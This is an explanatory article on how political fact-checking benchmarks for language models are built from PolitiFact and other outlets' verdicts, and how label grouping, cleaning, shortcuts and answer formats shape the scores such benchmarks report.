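# Automated Fact-Checking of Political Statements with Language Models: How Benchmarks Are Built from Published Verdicts, and What They Can Show

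## Political fact-checks and how they become test questions

In political fact-checking, reporters gather evidence about a politician's public statement and publish a judgement of its accuracy. PolitiFact, a US organisation, has done this since 2007, when a Florida newspaper, now the *Tampa Bay Times*, started it as an election-year project. The Poynter Institute, a non-profit journalism school, has owned it since 2018. PolitiFact says its database holds more than 18,000 fact-checks. Each one pairs a claim (a checkable statement about the world) with a verdict, the rating PolitiFact's editors gave it.

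A professional may need several hours or days to check a single claim, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021), and computer scientists have long wanted to automate some of this work. In 2014 Vlachos and Riedel proposed splitting it into steps that software could attempt one at a time: finding claims worth checking, finding evidence, and producing a verdict. Fact-checkers' archives were useful for the last step because they already paired claims with verdicts. Vlachos and Riedel's collection had 106 statements. Liar, which Wang published in 2017, had 12,836, with six possible verdicts. Researchers use collections like these as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for scoring and comparing systems, with the published verdicts as the answer key.

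The systems tested today are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which people already use to check facts. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 US adults, roughly 24% said they had used chatbots to fact-check something they had seen online or heard, though about 56% said they never used them to learn about politics. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, about four in ten said they search for information with chatbots, and 13% said they get news from them.

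A chatbot scores well on a PolitiFact benchmark by reproducing published verdicts. It can do this by checking the claims, but it can also do it in other ways, and the score alone does not distinguish between them. A high score is therefore not necessarily a reason to trust the chatbot. Following one claim through the whole process shows why.

### From a victory speech to a rating

Graham Platner won the Democratic primary for a US Senate seat in Maine on 9 June 2026. In his victory speech, he asked the Republican incumbent, Susan Collins, why she voted with Donald Trump 95% of the time if she was an independent voice. PolitiFact published its check the next day.

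PolitiFact's reporters search speeches, transcripts, advertisements and social media for statements to check, and readers suggest others. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, lists what the reporters consider: whether the statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it may leave a misleading impression, whether it is significant and not a slip of the tongue, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. Platner's line fits all of these well. It contains a number that reporters can look up, and it bears directly on Collins's reputation for moderation.

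Platner asked a question, but PolitiFact's headline turned it into a statement about Collins and quoted only his last few words. The headline therefore edits the claim before the article checks it, and a benchmark that copies the headline copies the edited version.

According to PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, its reporters look for earlier fact-checks, search databases, consult experts, prefer original documents and try to contact the speaker. In this case the central document was a vote analysis by CQ Roll Call, a news organisation that has studied presidential support in Congress since 1953. Sherman (2026) reported from this analysis that Collins had supported Trump's position on 94.6% of the 2025 votes that CQ analysed, and on about 90% during his first term. Most Republican senators scored 100%. A political scientist at the University of Maine told Sherman that the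 measure was legitimate but counted every vote equally, regardless of importance. Sherman also listed votes in which Collins opposed Trump, including her votes to convict him on an impeachment charge in 2021 and against his One Big Beautiful Bill in 2025. The article, *Sen. Susan Collins votes "with Donald Trump 95% of the time"*, lists 24 sources, including four interviews and two older PolitiFact checks of similar claims about other senators.

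Three editors decide each PolitiFact rating by majority vote, according to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019), a North Carolina broadcaster's reprint of PolitiFact's rules. The reporter first suggests a rating and settles on one with an assigning editor, who then brings in two more editors. Before the vote, the four of them discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it is open to another reading, whether the speaker gave evidence for it, and how PolitiFact has handled similar statements.

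Platner's claim shows why the second of these questions is needed. He didn't say what period he meant, and his figure is right to within half a point for 2025 but somewhat high for all of Collins's votes under Trump. PolitiFact took him to mean 2025, noted that the percentage alone leaves out her opposition on key measures, and rated the claim Mostly True.

That is the second step on the Truth-O-Meter, PolitiFact's six-step scale. The definitions below follow Adair, and they are unchanged in PolitiFact's later methodology text. The counts come from a listing on PolitiFact's site in July 2026 that covers 6,637 ratings, only part of the full archive.

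| Rating | Meaning | Checks in the listing |
|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | 750 |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification or more information | 1,051 |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context | 1,223 |
| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression | 1,095 |
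| False | Not accurate | 1,758 |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | 760 |

The scale measures more than accuracy. True and Mostly True both describe accurate statements but differ in how much the speaker left out. Half True and Mostly False differ in whether the omitted facts were "important" or "critical". False and Pants on Fire may differ only in how absurd the claim is. A model could therefore get every fact about Collins's voting record right and still choose a rating one step away from the editors'.

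PolitiFact also bases its ratings on the information available when the speaker made the statement, and it places the burden of proof on the speaker. *Can ChatGPT fact-check?* (Abels, 2023) describes online claims that attributed inflammatory remarks about religion to Kamala Harris and to Marjorie Taylor Greene. PolitiFact rated both attributions False because it found no evidence that either woman had made such remarks. A checker working under a different rule might have called them unproven. Given the same two claims, ChatGPT rated the Harris quotation false and declined to rate the Greene one.

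A rating can also depend on what the speaker implies, even when the numbers are not in dispute. In his State of the Union address in January 2012, Barack Obama said that businesses had created more than three million jobs in 22 months. Jacobson (2012), in *Have private-sector jobs grown by 3 million in 22 months*, reported that federal data put the gain at almost 3.16 million. In its first years PolitiFact would have taken such a claim literally and rated it True. By 2012 it was treating claims of this type as having two parts, the figure and the suggestion that the politician's policies had produced it. Economists generally give a single executive only modest credit for job growth. Adair (2012), in *Tuning the Truth-O-Meter*, recounts that the editors wavered between Half True and Mostly True before publishing Half True. The next morning, after hearing from readers, they decided that Obama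 had not claimed the credit as directly as they had thought, and changed the rating to Mostly True. A benchmark built from the archive contains a single label for this claim and no record of how close the decision was.

### Three ways to ask a model

A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict which word is likely to come next, then trained further to give useful replies. Without outside help, its information about the world comes from that text, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. When Abels tried the free version of ChatGPT on 40 PolitiFact claims in 2023, its cutoff was September 2021. It confused a new Florida bill with an old one and wrongly rated a claim about the RESTRICT Act, a bill that appeared nowhere in its training data.

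Training cutoffs move forward with each generation of models, so a claim made after one model's cutoff may fall before the next one's. Training data that ends in late 2025 cannot include Platner's speech, though it may include a good deal about Collins's earlier votes. Training data from the summer of 2026 may include Sherman's article and its verdict.

Researchers can test a model on a claim in three ways. They can give it the claim alone, so that it answers from memory, let it search the web, or supply documents with the claim and tell it to judge by those. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) compared the first two methods on PolitiFact claims, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the search condition, the model wrote its own Google queries, and the experimenters removed every result from PolitiFact because the model could otherwise have found the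 page with the rating.

DeVerna, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, used all three. Their prompt for the third method contained the speaker and the statement, followed by a block headed "fact-checking information". They instructed the model to rely on the most relevant parts of that block, consider details that might affect accuracy, and choose a label from a "Truth Scale" with a short explanation. If nothing in the block was relevant, the model was to choose a further label, "Not enough information". Three versions of Meta's Llama model alone produced 147,300 responses to 12,275 claims.

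The methods test different abilities. To answer correctly from memory, a model must have seen the facts, or the verdict, in its training data. With search, the result depends largely on the queries and the pages they return. When the researchers choose the documents, they have already done the part of the job that took Sherman the most effort, and the model's task is closer to reading comprehension.

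### A test item and its score

The test item made from the Platner fact-check is a few lines long and omits the interviews, the vote analysis and the editors' discussion.

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Graham Platner |
| Date and occasion | 9 June 2026, primary night speech |
| Claim | Sen. Susan Collins votes "with Donald Trump 95% of the time." |
| Labels to choose from | True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False, Pants on Fire |
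| Answer key, hidden from the model | Mostly True |

A model that returns "Mostly True" earns the same point however it reached that label. It may have found the vote data and the missing context and weighed them much as the editors did. It may have learned the article's contents in training. It may have no information about Collins's record and have picked a cautious label for a claim that contains an exact figure. It may also have guessed blindly among the six labels, which succeeds one time in six.

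Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. PolitiFact gave a Mostly True rating to the claim that George Washington had mandated smallpox vaccinations for his troops, because he had ordered inoculation by an older method. ChatGPT rated it False because vaccines did not yet exist. Both had the history right but disagreed about how literally to take one word. The simplest scoring rule also ignores how far a wrong answer is from the published verdict, so for the Platner item it penalizes "True" and "Pants on Fire" equally.

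The simplest score for a whole benchmark is accuracy, the share of answers that match the key. Accuracy can be very misleading when one label is much more common than the others. For example, if the key to a hypothetical test of 100 claims marks 20 as true and 80 as false, a model that always answers "false" would be 80% accurate.

| | Model answers "true" | Model answers "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
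| Key: true | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Key: false | 1 | 79 | 80 |

The model matches the key on 4 + 79 = 83 claims, an accuracy of 83%. Yet it labels 16 of the 20 true claims false. Precision and recall, which are calculated separately for each label, help reveal this. Precision is the share of the model's "true" answers that are correct, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. Recall is the share of the true claims that the model labels true, here 4 out of 20, or 20%.

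F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, and is low if either one is low. For the label "true", it is 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 / (0.80 + 0.20) = 0.32. For "false", with 83% precision and 99% recall, it is 0.90. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, here 0.61, so the 20 true claims count as much as the 80 false ones.

Each of these figures needs a comparison, usually the majority baseline, which is the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. In the invented test, that program answers "false" all 100 times and has an accuracy of 80%, three points below the model's. Its macro-F1 is only 0.44 because it never identifies a true claim.

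On PolitiFact's real ratings, the baseline depends heavily on how the benchmark's makers group the six steps. If they keep all six separate, always answering "False" would match 26% of the 6,637 ratings in the July 2026 listing. If they merge the top three steps into "true" and the bottom three into "false", the baseline rises to 54%. If they count only True and Mostly True as "true", it rises to 73%. An accuracy of 70% would be far above the baseline with six separate steps, but below it with the last grouping.

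## Selecting, cleaning and labelling the claims

Benchmark makers have to clean PolitiFact's archive before using it as a test, because some entries rate something other than accuracy, some no longer have their article, and some reveal the verdict in the wording of the claim. They must also decide whether to keep the archive's mix of verdicts, speakers and parties. These choices determine the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common verdict, and therefore how impressive a given score is.

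*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced Liar, the first large collection of fact-checked statements. Its 12,836 statements, mostly from 2007 to 2016, were downloaded from PolitiFact's data feed, and the mix of speakers was left unchanged. Republicans made 5,687 of the statements and Democrats 4,150, while 2,185 came from sources without a party, such as Facebook posts. The verdicts happened to be fairly even, with 1,050 statements labelled Pants on Fire and between 2,063 and 2,638 for each of the other five labels, so the majority baseline was only 20.8% accurate on the test set.

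Some of those verdicts came from PolitiFact's Flip-O-Meter, which rates whether a politician has changed position on an issue, rather than from the Truth-O-Meter. When Wang converted the Flip-O-Meter's three ratings to the Truth-O-Meter scale, Full Flop became False, Half Flip became Half True and No Flip became True. As a result, a statement could be labelled False solely because the speaker had once held another view. A model that checked the statement itself and found it accurate would be marked wrong.

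### Counting down from the full archive

By October 2024 the archive had roughly doubled. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, which compared all three ways of asking a model, began with a crawl of the whole archive and changed very little of the data.

| Step | Claims left |
|---|---|
| Items crawled from PolitiFact's site | 25,224 |
| Minus 298 Flip-O-Meter items | 24,926 |
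| Minus 55 fact-checks in Spanish | 24,871 |
| Minus 260 without a usable article | 24,611 |
| Random half of each year's claims, for the cheaper models | 12,306 |
| Smaller sample from that half, for the more expensive models | 6,153 |
| Claims in each sample with a valid answer from every model | 12,275 and 6,137 |

DeVerna and colleagues dropped the Flip-O-Meter items because they do not rate accuracy, and the Spanish articles because their software could not parse them reliably. There was nothing wrong with the last 260 claims themselves. For 148 the article came back empty, for 12 it had fewer than 200 characters, and 100 fell to errors in data collection. A model answering from memory needs no article. But the researchers also wanted to test each claim with a set of article summaries at hand, so the most demanding method decided which claims all the methods could use. (They count 24,451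 finished summaries, which is 160 short of 24,611. Since 160 is also the number of empty and very short articles, they may have subtracted those twice.)

Cleaning removed only 613 items, or 2.4% of the crawl. The later cuts saved money. Taking half of each year's claims kept the years in proportion, which is sensible because the mix of verdicts has changed. No label covers more than 21% of the statements in Liar, but in the sample of 6,137, False covers 31% and True covers 10%.

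The crawl also recorded the date of each statement, but the researchers left it out of the prompt. The date matters for a claim like Platner's, which fits 2025 better than Trump's first term.

### Claims that contain their own verdict

Removing broken entries does not catch entries that are intact but contain no claim. *VeryfIT* (Gili, Patti and colleagues, 2024) is a true-or-false test of 2,021 claims from the archive of Pagella Politica, an Italian fact-checking outlet active since 2012. Reading the data, the researchers found that about 170 entries were not claims. When an article checked several statements, the statement field held only a title of the type "this politician on that topic". The researchers searched for entries that did not open with a quotation mark, checked them by hand and removed the titles.

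In about 30 other entries, the field held the outlet's conclusion. One read, in translation, "Giulia Grillo is wrong: Italian doctors and nurses are not the lowest paid". Gili and colleagues changed it to "Italian doctors and nurses are the lowest paid", the claim Pagella Politica had rated false. Without the change, a model could have gained a point by answering "false" because of the words "is wrong", without any knowledge of Italian salaries, or lost a point by correctly judging the whole sentence to be true.

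The metadata accompanying a claim can also reveal its verdict. In Liar, Wang included a "credit history" for each speaker, which counts the speaker's ratings in every category below True. The count includes the statement being tested, so Wang warned users to subtract it first. If a speaker has only one rating in the archive, the unsubtracted history reveals the verdict, because it shows a 1 for the correct label or all zeros if the rating was True.

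VeryfIT has a similar problem. One of the two sample records in the paper includes the topic tag *panzana pazzesca*, the name of Pagella Politica's lowest rating, which is equivalent to Pants on Fire. The prompt that Gili and colleagues suggest contains only the statement and its date, so it leaves the tag out. A researcher who added the tags as context would reveal the verdict to the model.

### Leaving out the half-truths

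VeryfIT draws on *CheckIT!*, an earlier collection by some of the same researchers. For that collection, Gili, Passaro and Caselli (2023) retrieved 4,547 fact-checked claims from Pagella Politica and kept 3,577, made by 317 politicians and other public figures. The outlet had used a five-step scale for years and then replaced it with written conclusions such as "the politician is right". The researchers could not place these reliably on the old scale, and dropping them would have removed 270 of the newest claims. They therefore reduced the scale to three labels and sorted the written conclusions into these by hand. This gave 1,255 claims labelled True, 1,512 Imprecise and 810 False.

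To keep the task simple, VeryfIT leaves out everything under Imprecise. That was the largest group, 42% of CheckIT!, and it was wider than the name "half-true" suggests, because it combined the Italian equivalents of Mostly True and Half True. Platner's claim about Collins would have gone, and so would Obama's three million jobs, under either of the ratings that PolitiFact gave it. VeryfIT keeps 1,196 true claims and 825 false ones. (The published CheckIT! has only 810 false claims, so the researchers must have worked from a somewhat different version.)

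Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan (2025) picked 150 statements by hand for *FACT5* and labelled them on a five-step scale. Their results suggest how leaving out half-truths affects a test. They gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, a program that searched the web for each part of a statement, ran it three times and counted the attempt closest to the answer key. The model matched 22% of the True statements and 22% of the Half True ones, but its errors differed. When it missed a True statement, it most often answered Mostly True, which would still be correct in a two-way test. It labelled 40% of the Half True statements Mostly True and 33% Mostly False, and a two-way test would have no sensible way to score those answers. With only 27 statements per label, the percentages are rough, but they suggest that a model is least consistent about whether a claim is closer to true or false when the claim is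 a half-truth.

Dropping a label can also change the mix of dates in a test. In CheckIT!, 294 of the 706 claims from 2013 were Imprecise, against 16 of 235 from 2022, probably because of the switch to written conclusions. Once these are dropped, the remaining claims are mostly true up to 2016 and mostly false from 2020. On CheckIT!'s yearly counts, a program that answered "true" to everything up to 2019 and "false" to everything later would match the verdict on about 67% of the remaining claims, against 60% for always answering "true". VeryfIT's prompt includes the date, for the good reason that many claims are true only at a particular time.

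### Dropping anonymous posts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the verdict without anyone checking the claim. The date is one in the Italian data, and the source of a claim can be a stronger one in PolitiFact's archive. For *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) collected 23,495 English-language PolitiFact checks up to January 2024. They removed the 5,639 claims, almost a quarter, that had no public figure behind them, which left 17,856. The removed claims were mainly social media posts, and PolitiFact had rated most of them false. The researchers also merged the Pants on Fire rating into False because they wanted to measure truthfulness, not ridiculousness.

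Comparing their set with the 6,137 claims of DeVerna and colleagues, who kept the posts, gives an idea of the effect.

| | With posts (6,137 claims) | Without posts (17,856 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 10% | 14% |
| False and Pants on Fire together | 45% | 29% |
| Top three steps, grouped as "true" | 40% | 53% |
| Bottom three steps, grouped as "false" | 60% | 47% |

The gap is far too large to be explained by the two collections ending nine months apart or by one of them being a sample. When the verdicts are grouped into "true" and "false", "false" is more common in the set with posts and "true" is more common in the set without them. A model that tends to answer "false" would therefore score higher on the first set even if it were no better at checking the claims there.

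Posts are also identifiable from the prompt that DeVerna and colleagues used, which names the originator of each claim. For posts, this is a phrase such as "Facebook Posts" or "Viral Image". One such claim was that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on farmland owned by Bill Gates. A model that answered "False" to every claim attributed to a viral image would usually be right or nearly right.

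Removing the posts prevents models from using this shortcut, but it also removes claims that circulate online, which are among those people ask chatbots to check. A score on the 17,856 claims is good evidence of how well a model checks statements by named public figures, but only weak evidence of how well it checks rumours.

Sahitaj and colleagues also tested how well the wording of the remaining claims predicts their verdicts. They trained a small language model, ModernBERT, on the claims alone, without speaker, occasion or evidence. With two labels it was right 67% of the time, 14 percentage points above what always choosing the more common label would achieve. With five labels it was right 29.6% of the time, compared with 29.3% for always answering "false". Claims from the upper and lower halves of the scale apparently differ a little in wording, though part of the 14-point gain may come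 from knowledge ModernBERT picked up from its original training text.

CheckIT! offers a cleaner version of this check. Gili, Passaro and Caselli trained a program that only counts words and letter sequences, so it had no information beyond the claims in the training portion. Its macro-F1 on three labels was 0.42, against 0.195 for the majority baseline. They took this low score as a sign of limited bias, but it is more than twice the baseline. However, politicians repeat themselves, so some of the gain may come from similar claims in both the training and test portions.

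These patterns help a trained classifier more than they help a chatbot, because the classifier can learn them from thousands of claims labelled with verdicts. A chatbot given no such examples benefits only where its existing tendencies happen to fit the data, for example if it already tends to rate viral images as false.

### Equal numbers from each political side

Gili and colleagues made a second, smaller version of VeryfIT balanced by political orientation, reasoning that each side favours its own topics and phrases. They removed about 400 claims that had no information on the speaker's orientation, which left 1,617. After looking up each party's position on Wikipedia, they sorted the claims into left, centre, right and "transverse", a group for the Five Star Movement, holders of non-partisan offices and unaffiliated experts. They then took 88 claims from each group, 352 in all, and wrote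 clarified versions of 43 of them.

| Side | All claims: true / false | Share true | Balanced subset: true / false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 367 / 138 | 73% | 64 / 24 | 73% |
| Centre | 105 / 82 | 56% | 46 / 42 | 52% |
| Right | 243 / 327 | 43% | 40 / 48 | 45% |
| Transverse | 209 / 146 | 59% | 50 / 38 | 57% |
| Total | 924 / 693 | 57% | 200 / 152 | 57% |

In the balanced subset, each side has the same weight in the overall score, so a model's knowledge of the right's favourite subjects raises its score less. Side and verdict are still linked, however. A program given only the speaker's side, answering "false" for the right and "true" for everyone else, would match 62% of the full 1,617 claims, five points above the majority baseline, and 59% of the balanced subset, two points above. VeryfIT's prompt does not name the speaker, so to use this link a model would have to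 guess the side from the wording or recognise the quotation.

The researchers could have removed the link between political side and verdict altogether by taking equal numbers of true and false claims from each side. The smallest group, false claims from the centre, has 82 claims, so they could have used 82 of each kind per side, or 656 in total. But a score on a fully balanced set would no longer estimate performance on Pagella Politica's archive, where the sides do differ, whether because of what the politicians say or because of which statements the outlet picks. Reporting a model's results separately for true and false claims on each side would avoid this choice, since anyone could then weight the results to suit their purpose.

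### Equal numbers of each verdict

FACT5 balances its labels, with 27 statements for each except False, which has 42 because Chowdhury and colleagues wanted to reflect the importance of catching falsehoods. A model that always answered "False" would therefore be 28% accurate. To fill every category, they used checks that four outlets published between January 2024 and January 2025: PolitiFact (111 statements), CNN (15), the *Washington Post* (14) and Snopes (10).

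A benchmark that draws on several outlets has to convert their ratings to one scale. The *Post* awards "Pinocchios", and Chowdhury and colleagues treat one as Mostly True, two as Half True, three as Mostly False and four as False. They convert Snopes's "Mixture" to Half True. The published conversion table has no column for CNN, so readers cannot tell how CNN's 15 statements got their labels. The conversions also assume that the outlets set the boundaries between ratings in the same places, which the data cannot confirm. For example, none of the 14 statements from the *Post* is True or Mostly True. This may be because of which claims the newspaper chose to check, how strictly it rated them or how few there are.

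The statements are also harder than average because the researchers preferred ones that take several steps of reasoning to check. There are only 150 of them, so if a model gets half right, the margin of error is about eight percentage points in either direction. FACT5 can therefore distinguish a good system from a bad one, but not two similar systems from each other.

### True claims made from false ones

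Selection can balance verdicts only if the archive contains enough true claims, which may not be the case across the world's fact-checkers. For *VERITAS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) gathered about 398,000 fact-checks that publishers had tagged in a common format called ClaimReview. Many of them concern pictures and videos on social media. They estimate that only about 0.3% of the fact-checks yield an "intact" claim, meaning one that is accurate, leaves no false impression and shows any picture or video in its proper context. They call the others "compromised", so a program that always gave that answer would be right about 99.7% of the time.

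Their benchmark, also called VERITAS, gains 1,000 claims every quarter so that some are always too recent for models to have seen in training. An automated process does nearly all the work. It keeps fact-checks from members of two professional networks, which left 335,000, then looks for a readable article and for the original post. More than half of the fact-checks that reached the search for a post failed it. Language models rewrite the surviving claims as self-contained sentences, because the raw text is often incomplete or reveals the verdict. Four models then read each article and score the claim, and the process discards claims on which they disagree strongly. This produced about 36,000 claims, nearly all compromised. (The researchers stopped processing when they had enough, so the fall from 398,000 is not all due to rejection.)

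The researchers made the missing true claims out of false ones, a step they call rectification, because balancing the set by discarding compromised claims would have left only about 300 claims. One of their later experiments used "all" the original intact claims, and there were 147.

GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro received a compromised claim with an explanation of what was wrong and rewrote the text to make it true, leaving any picture or video unchanged. Another model checked that the new text fitted the picture and that the claim was "shareable", meaning relevant, not overly specific and worth passing on. Of about 32,000 rewritten claims, 23% failed the shareability check. The rest went through the four-model scoring again, and each one that passed replaced the false claim it came from. Around 17,000 remained. The current release has 12,453 intact claims, the same number of compromised ones,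 and 94 in between.

An example from Liar shows how rectifying a claim can change its style. In the speech that launched his presidential campaign, Donald Trump said that US economic growth is never below zero. PolitiFact rated this Pants on Fire, because growth had been negative 42 times in 68 years. A rectified version, invented here for illustration, might read: "US economic growth has been below zero 42 times in 68 years." That is true, but it sounds more like a fact-checker than a campaign speech. If many rectified claims are this exact, or include the qualifications in the articles they are based on, precision becomes a clue that a claim is true. The shareability check should remove the worst cases, and the earlier rewriting of all claims into tidy sentences should narrow the difference in style. Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge that some rectified claims remain wordy or unnatural.

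Rectification also changes the kind of true claim in the test. The true claims in PolitiFact's archive are mostly ones that somebody had reason to doubt, like Platner's 95%, so they test whether a model can accept a surprising but true statement. A rectified claim is a false claim that has been corrected, and the corrected version may not sound doubtful. A model that is too quick to reject surprising truths could therefore do better on VERITAS than on true claims that people actually made.

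The researchers looked for such effects in two ways. At least two human annotators judged each of 204 claims using three categories. They agreed with the automatic verdict on 97.5% of the claims and flagged quality problems in about 5%. This supports the labels but does not rule out a pattern in the wording, so the researchers also asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to judge the 147 original intact claims, 300 rectified ones and 300 compromised ones. If rectified claims were recognisable by their style, the models should have found them easier than the originals. Both did slightly worse on them, with GPT-5.2 matching the labels on 66% of rectified claims and 71% of originals, and Gemini 3 Pro on 84% and 88%.

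The result was less clear on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. GPT-5.2 did better on the rectified claims than on the originals (0.46 against 0.58, where lower is better), while Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both. GPT-5.2 may have done better on the rectified claims because it had written many of them, but with only 147 originals the difference may also be chance.

Neither model had any examples to learn from in this experiment, and a clue in the wording is most useful to a system trained on labelled claims. VERITAS has plenty of these, with 25 quarters of data available to researchers. A stricter test would use the word-counting program that Gili, Passaro and Caselli ran on Italian claims. The program would be trained on the text of past quarters, without pictures or evidence, and then tested on whether it can tell intact from compromised claims in a new quarter.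 Rothermel and colleagues leave tests that involve training to future work.

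## Answer options and distractors

After choosing the claims, benchmark makers decide which answers a model may give. They can offer all six of PolitiFact's ratings or merge them into fewer labels, ask the model to pick out a true statement from among false ones, and allow or forbid the answer "I don't know". The same model can score 36% or 71% on the same claims depending only on these choices.

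### From five labels to two

Sahitaj and colleagues compared three sets of labels on four of Meta's Llama 3 models, using a collection of 17,856 claims that leaves out anonymous posts. The five-label set is the Truth-O-Meter with Pants on Fire counted as False. The three-label set also merges True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False, leaving Half True in the middle. The two-label set moves Half True to the "true" side. Each model judged every claim three times, and the researchers kept the majority answer. The table gives the accuracy of their smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters, and of the better of the two with 70 billion.

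| Labels | Always giving the most common label | 3B model, no evidence | 70B model, no evidence | 70B model with web search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 29.3% | 27.3% | 35.7% | 40.5% |
| Three | 47.3% | 46.4% | 55.6% | 58.9% |
| Two | 52.7% | 50.4% | 70.7% | 73.4% |

The small model's accuracy nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom, yet without evidence it never beats the baseline. The large model does gain something real. With five labels and no evidence, it covers 9% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, and with two labels it covers 38%. (The paper also reports F1 scores, but those for two labels contain an error. Micro-F1, which pools all claims, has to equal accuracy when every claim gets exactly one label, yet the small model has 62.4% on one and 50.4% on the other.)

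Merging labels raises accuracy because many wrong answers are only one step away from the right one. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* samples 500 claims for each of the six ratings from a set of 21,152. Suppose a model taking such a balanced test rates every claim one step too harshly, except Pants on Fire claims, which it gets right because no harsher rating exists. It matches the key on one claim in six, or 17%, the same as random guessing. With two labels, the same answers are 83% correct, because only the Half True claims cross the line between "true" and "false".

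According to *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, Hoes and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 matched nearly 70% of PolitiFact's verdicts when it chose between true and false. On the full scale, it gave the right label to only 10% of the True claims and 47% of the Mostly True ones. The model may have avoided the unqualified top label, which would not lower its score in a two-way test.

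Sahitaj and colleagues found no reliable difference in the quality of models' explanations between two, three and five labels. They had each model justify its verdict and scored the justifications with TIGERScore, a program that subtracts points for each error it detects. The low scores on five-label verdicts may therefore reflect the difficulty of matching the editors' exact label more than how well the models handled the claims, though TIGERScore is itself a language model and may miss factual errors.

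Studies also differ in whether they count Half True as true or false, which changes the baseline of a two-way test. Sahitaj and colleagues counted it as true, as did *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (2025), which used the Liar collection. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, counted it as false when they tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. Doing the same in the Llama 3 study would raise the baseline from 53% to 67%, so "true or false" accuracy can't always be compared between studies.

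Researchers could avoid much of this by asking for a rating on the full scale and publishing a table of the model's answers for each rating in the answer key. Anyone could then merge the labels either way. Sahitaj and colleagues asked the question again for each set of labels, so their results do not separate the effect of merging labels from the effect of asking a simpler question.

### Real statements as distractors

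A test can have the model pick one statement out of several instead of assigning a label. The wrong options are called distractors. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) describes a test of this kind that uses political claims from Demagog.cz, a Czech project that publishes verdicts on politicians' statements. ELOQUENT is a yearly series of shared tasks, in which organisers set the questions and research teams enter their own systems.

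Each Demagog entry contains a short excerpt from what the politician said, a long analysis and a verdict, which can be true, untrue, misleading or impossible to decide. In one version of the test, the model received one analysis and up to five statements by the same politician, labelled A to E. It had to pick the statement the analysis was about and say whether that statement was true or false. If none fitted, the right answer was "UNKNOWABLE". Another version reversed this, giving the model one statement and up to five analyses. The models read the statements and analyses in English machine translation.

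In the published example, the analysis describes Czech aid programmes during the Covid-19 pandemic and concludes that a statement by the politician Marian Jurečka is true. Statement A is about pensions and statement B is about a proposal with eleven measures. Statement C says that three ministries share the tools of assistance, and it names the ministries and a programme called Antivirus. The right answer is "TRUE, SECTION C". A reader who knows nothing about Czech politics can find C by looking for "Antivirus" in both texts and "TRUE" in the last line of the analysis.

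Šindelář and Bojar took the distractors from the same speaker to make the match harder, but the names of ministries and other politicians still revealed the right statement. To measure the effect, they counted the words that each statement shared with the analysis. The systems picked the right statement 83% of the time when its overlap was at least 1.5 times that of any distractor, and 44% of the time on the other items. The 39-point gap suggests that much of the success came from matching vocabulary, though word overlap is a sensible clue for matching two texts and the two groups of items may differ in other ways.

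The organisers also checked whether the systems could read the verdict from the wording of the analyses. In the version with several analyses, some contained the phrase "as true" or "as untrue", which always agreed with the published verdict. The systems got the truth value right in 58% of these items and in 41% of the others. If they had used the phrase, they should have got almost all of the first group right. But the systems were small even for 2025 (the organisers' own entry was GPT-4.1-nano), so these figures are a poor guide to larger models.

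The test's makers call its questions "obfuscated" because the answer sits among unrelated material, but the claims are worded no more vaguely than in the archive. Since the analysis contains the verdict, a right answer shows that the model found and read the relevant passage, but not that it could have checked Jurečka's statement. ELOQUENT describes its successor task for 2026, which the organisers developed with the OECD, as creating and scoring exam questions, and does not mention fact-checks.

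The main measure for such answers was ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response in the same order. The response "FALSE, SECTION C" contains two of the three words in "TRUE, SECTION C", so it scores 67 out of 100 even though its verdict is wrong. "FALSE, SECTION A" gets both the verdict and the section wrong and still scores 33. The best system averaged 71 when it had to pick a statement, barely above the 67 it would have scored by always picking the right statement and giving the wrong verdict. A language model that one team entered as a grader did even worse on the Jurečka example, giving full marks to all three systems' answers although two of them had "FALSE".

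### An invented question and its clues

Demagog's distractors are real statements by politicians. Test makers can also write their own, as they often do for general-knowledge questions. No published political fact-checking test seems to set a fact-checker's finding among invented alternatives, so the following item is made up for illustration. It uses PolitiFact's check of Graham Platner's claim about Susan Collins and hides the names.

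*In June 2026 a candidate said that a Republican senator votes with the president 95% of the time. What did fact-checkers find?*

| Option | What a model could notice |
|---|---|
| A. The senator has never voted with the president. | A Republican senator who never backs a Republican president is very unlikely |
| B. The figure is about right for 2025, but it leaves out her opposition on some key measures. | Correct |
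| C. The figure describes how often she voted with Joe Biden in 2025. | Biden left office in January 2025 |
| D. The figure is about right for the president's first term, but far too high for 2025. | Only the voting record rules this out |

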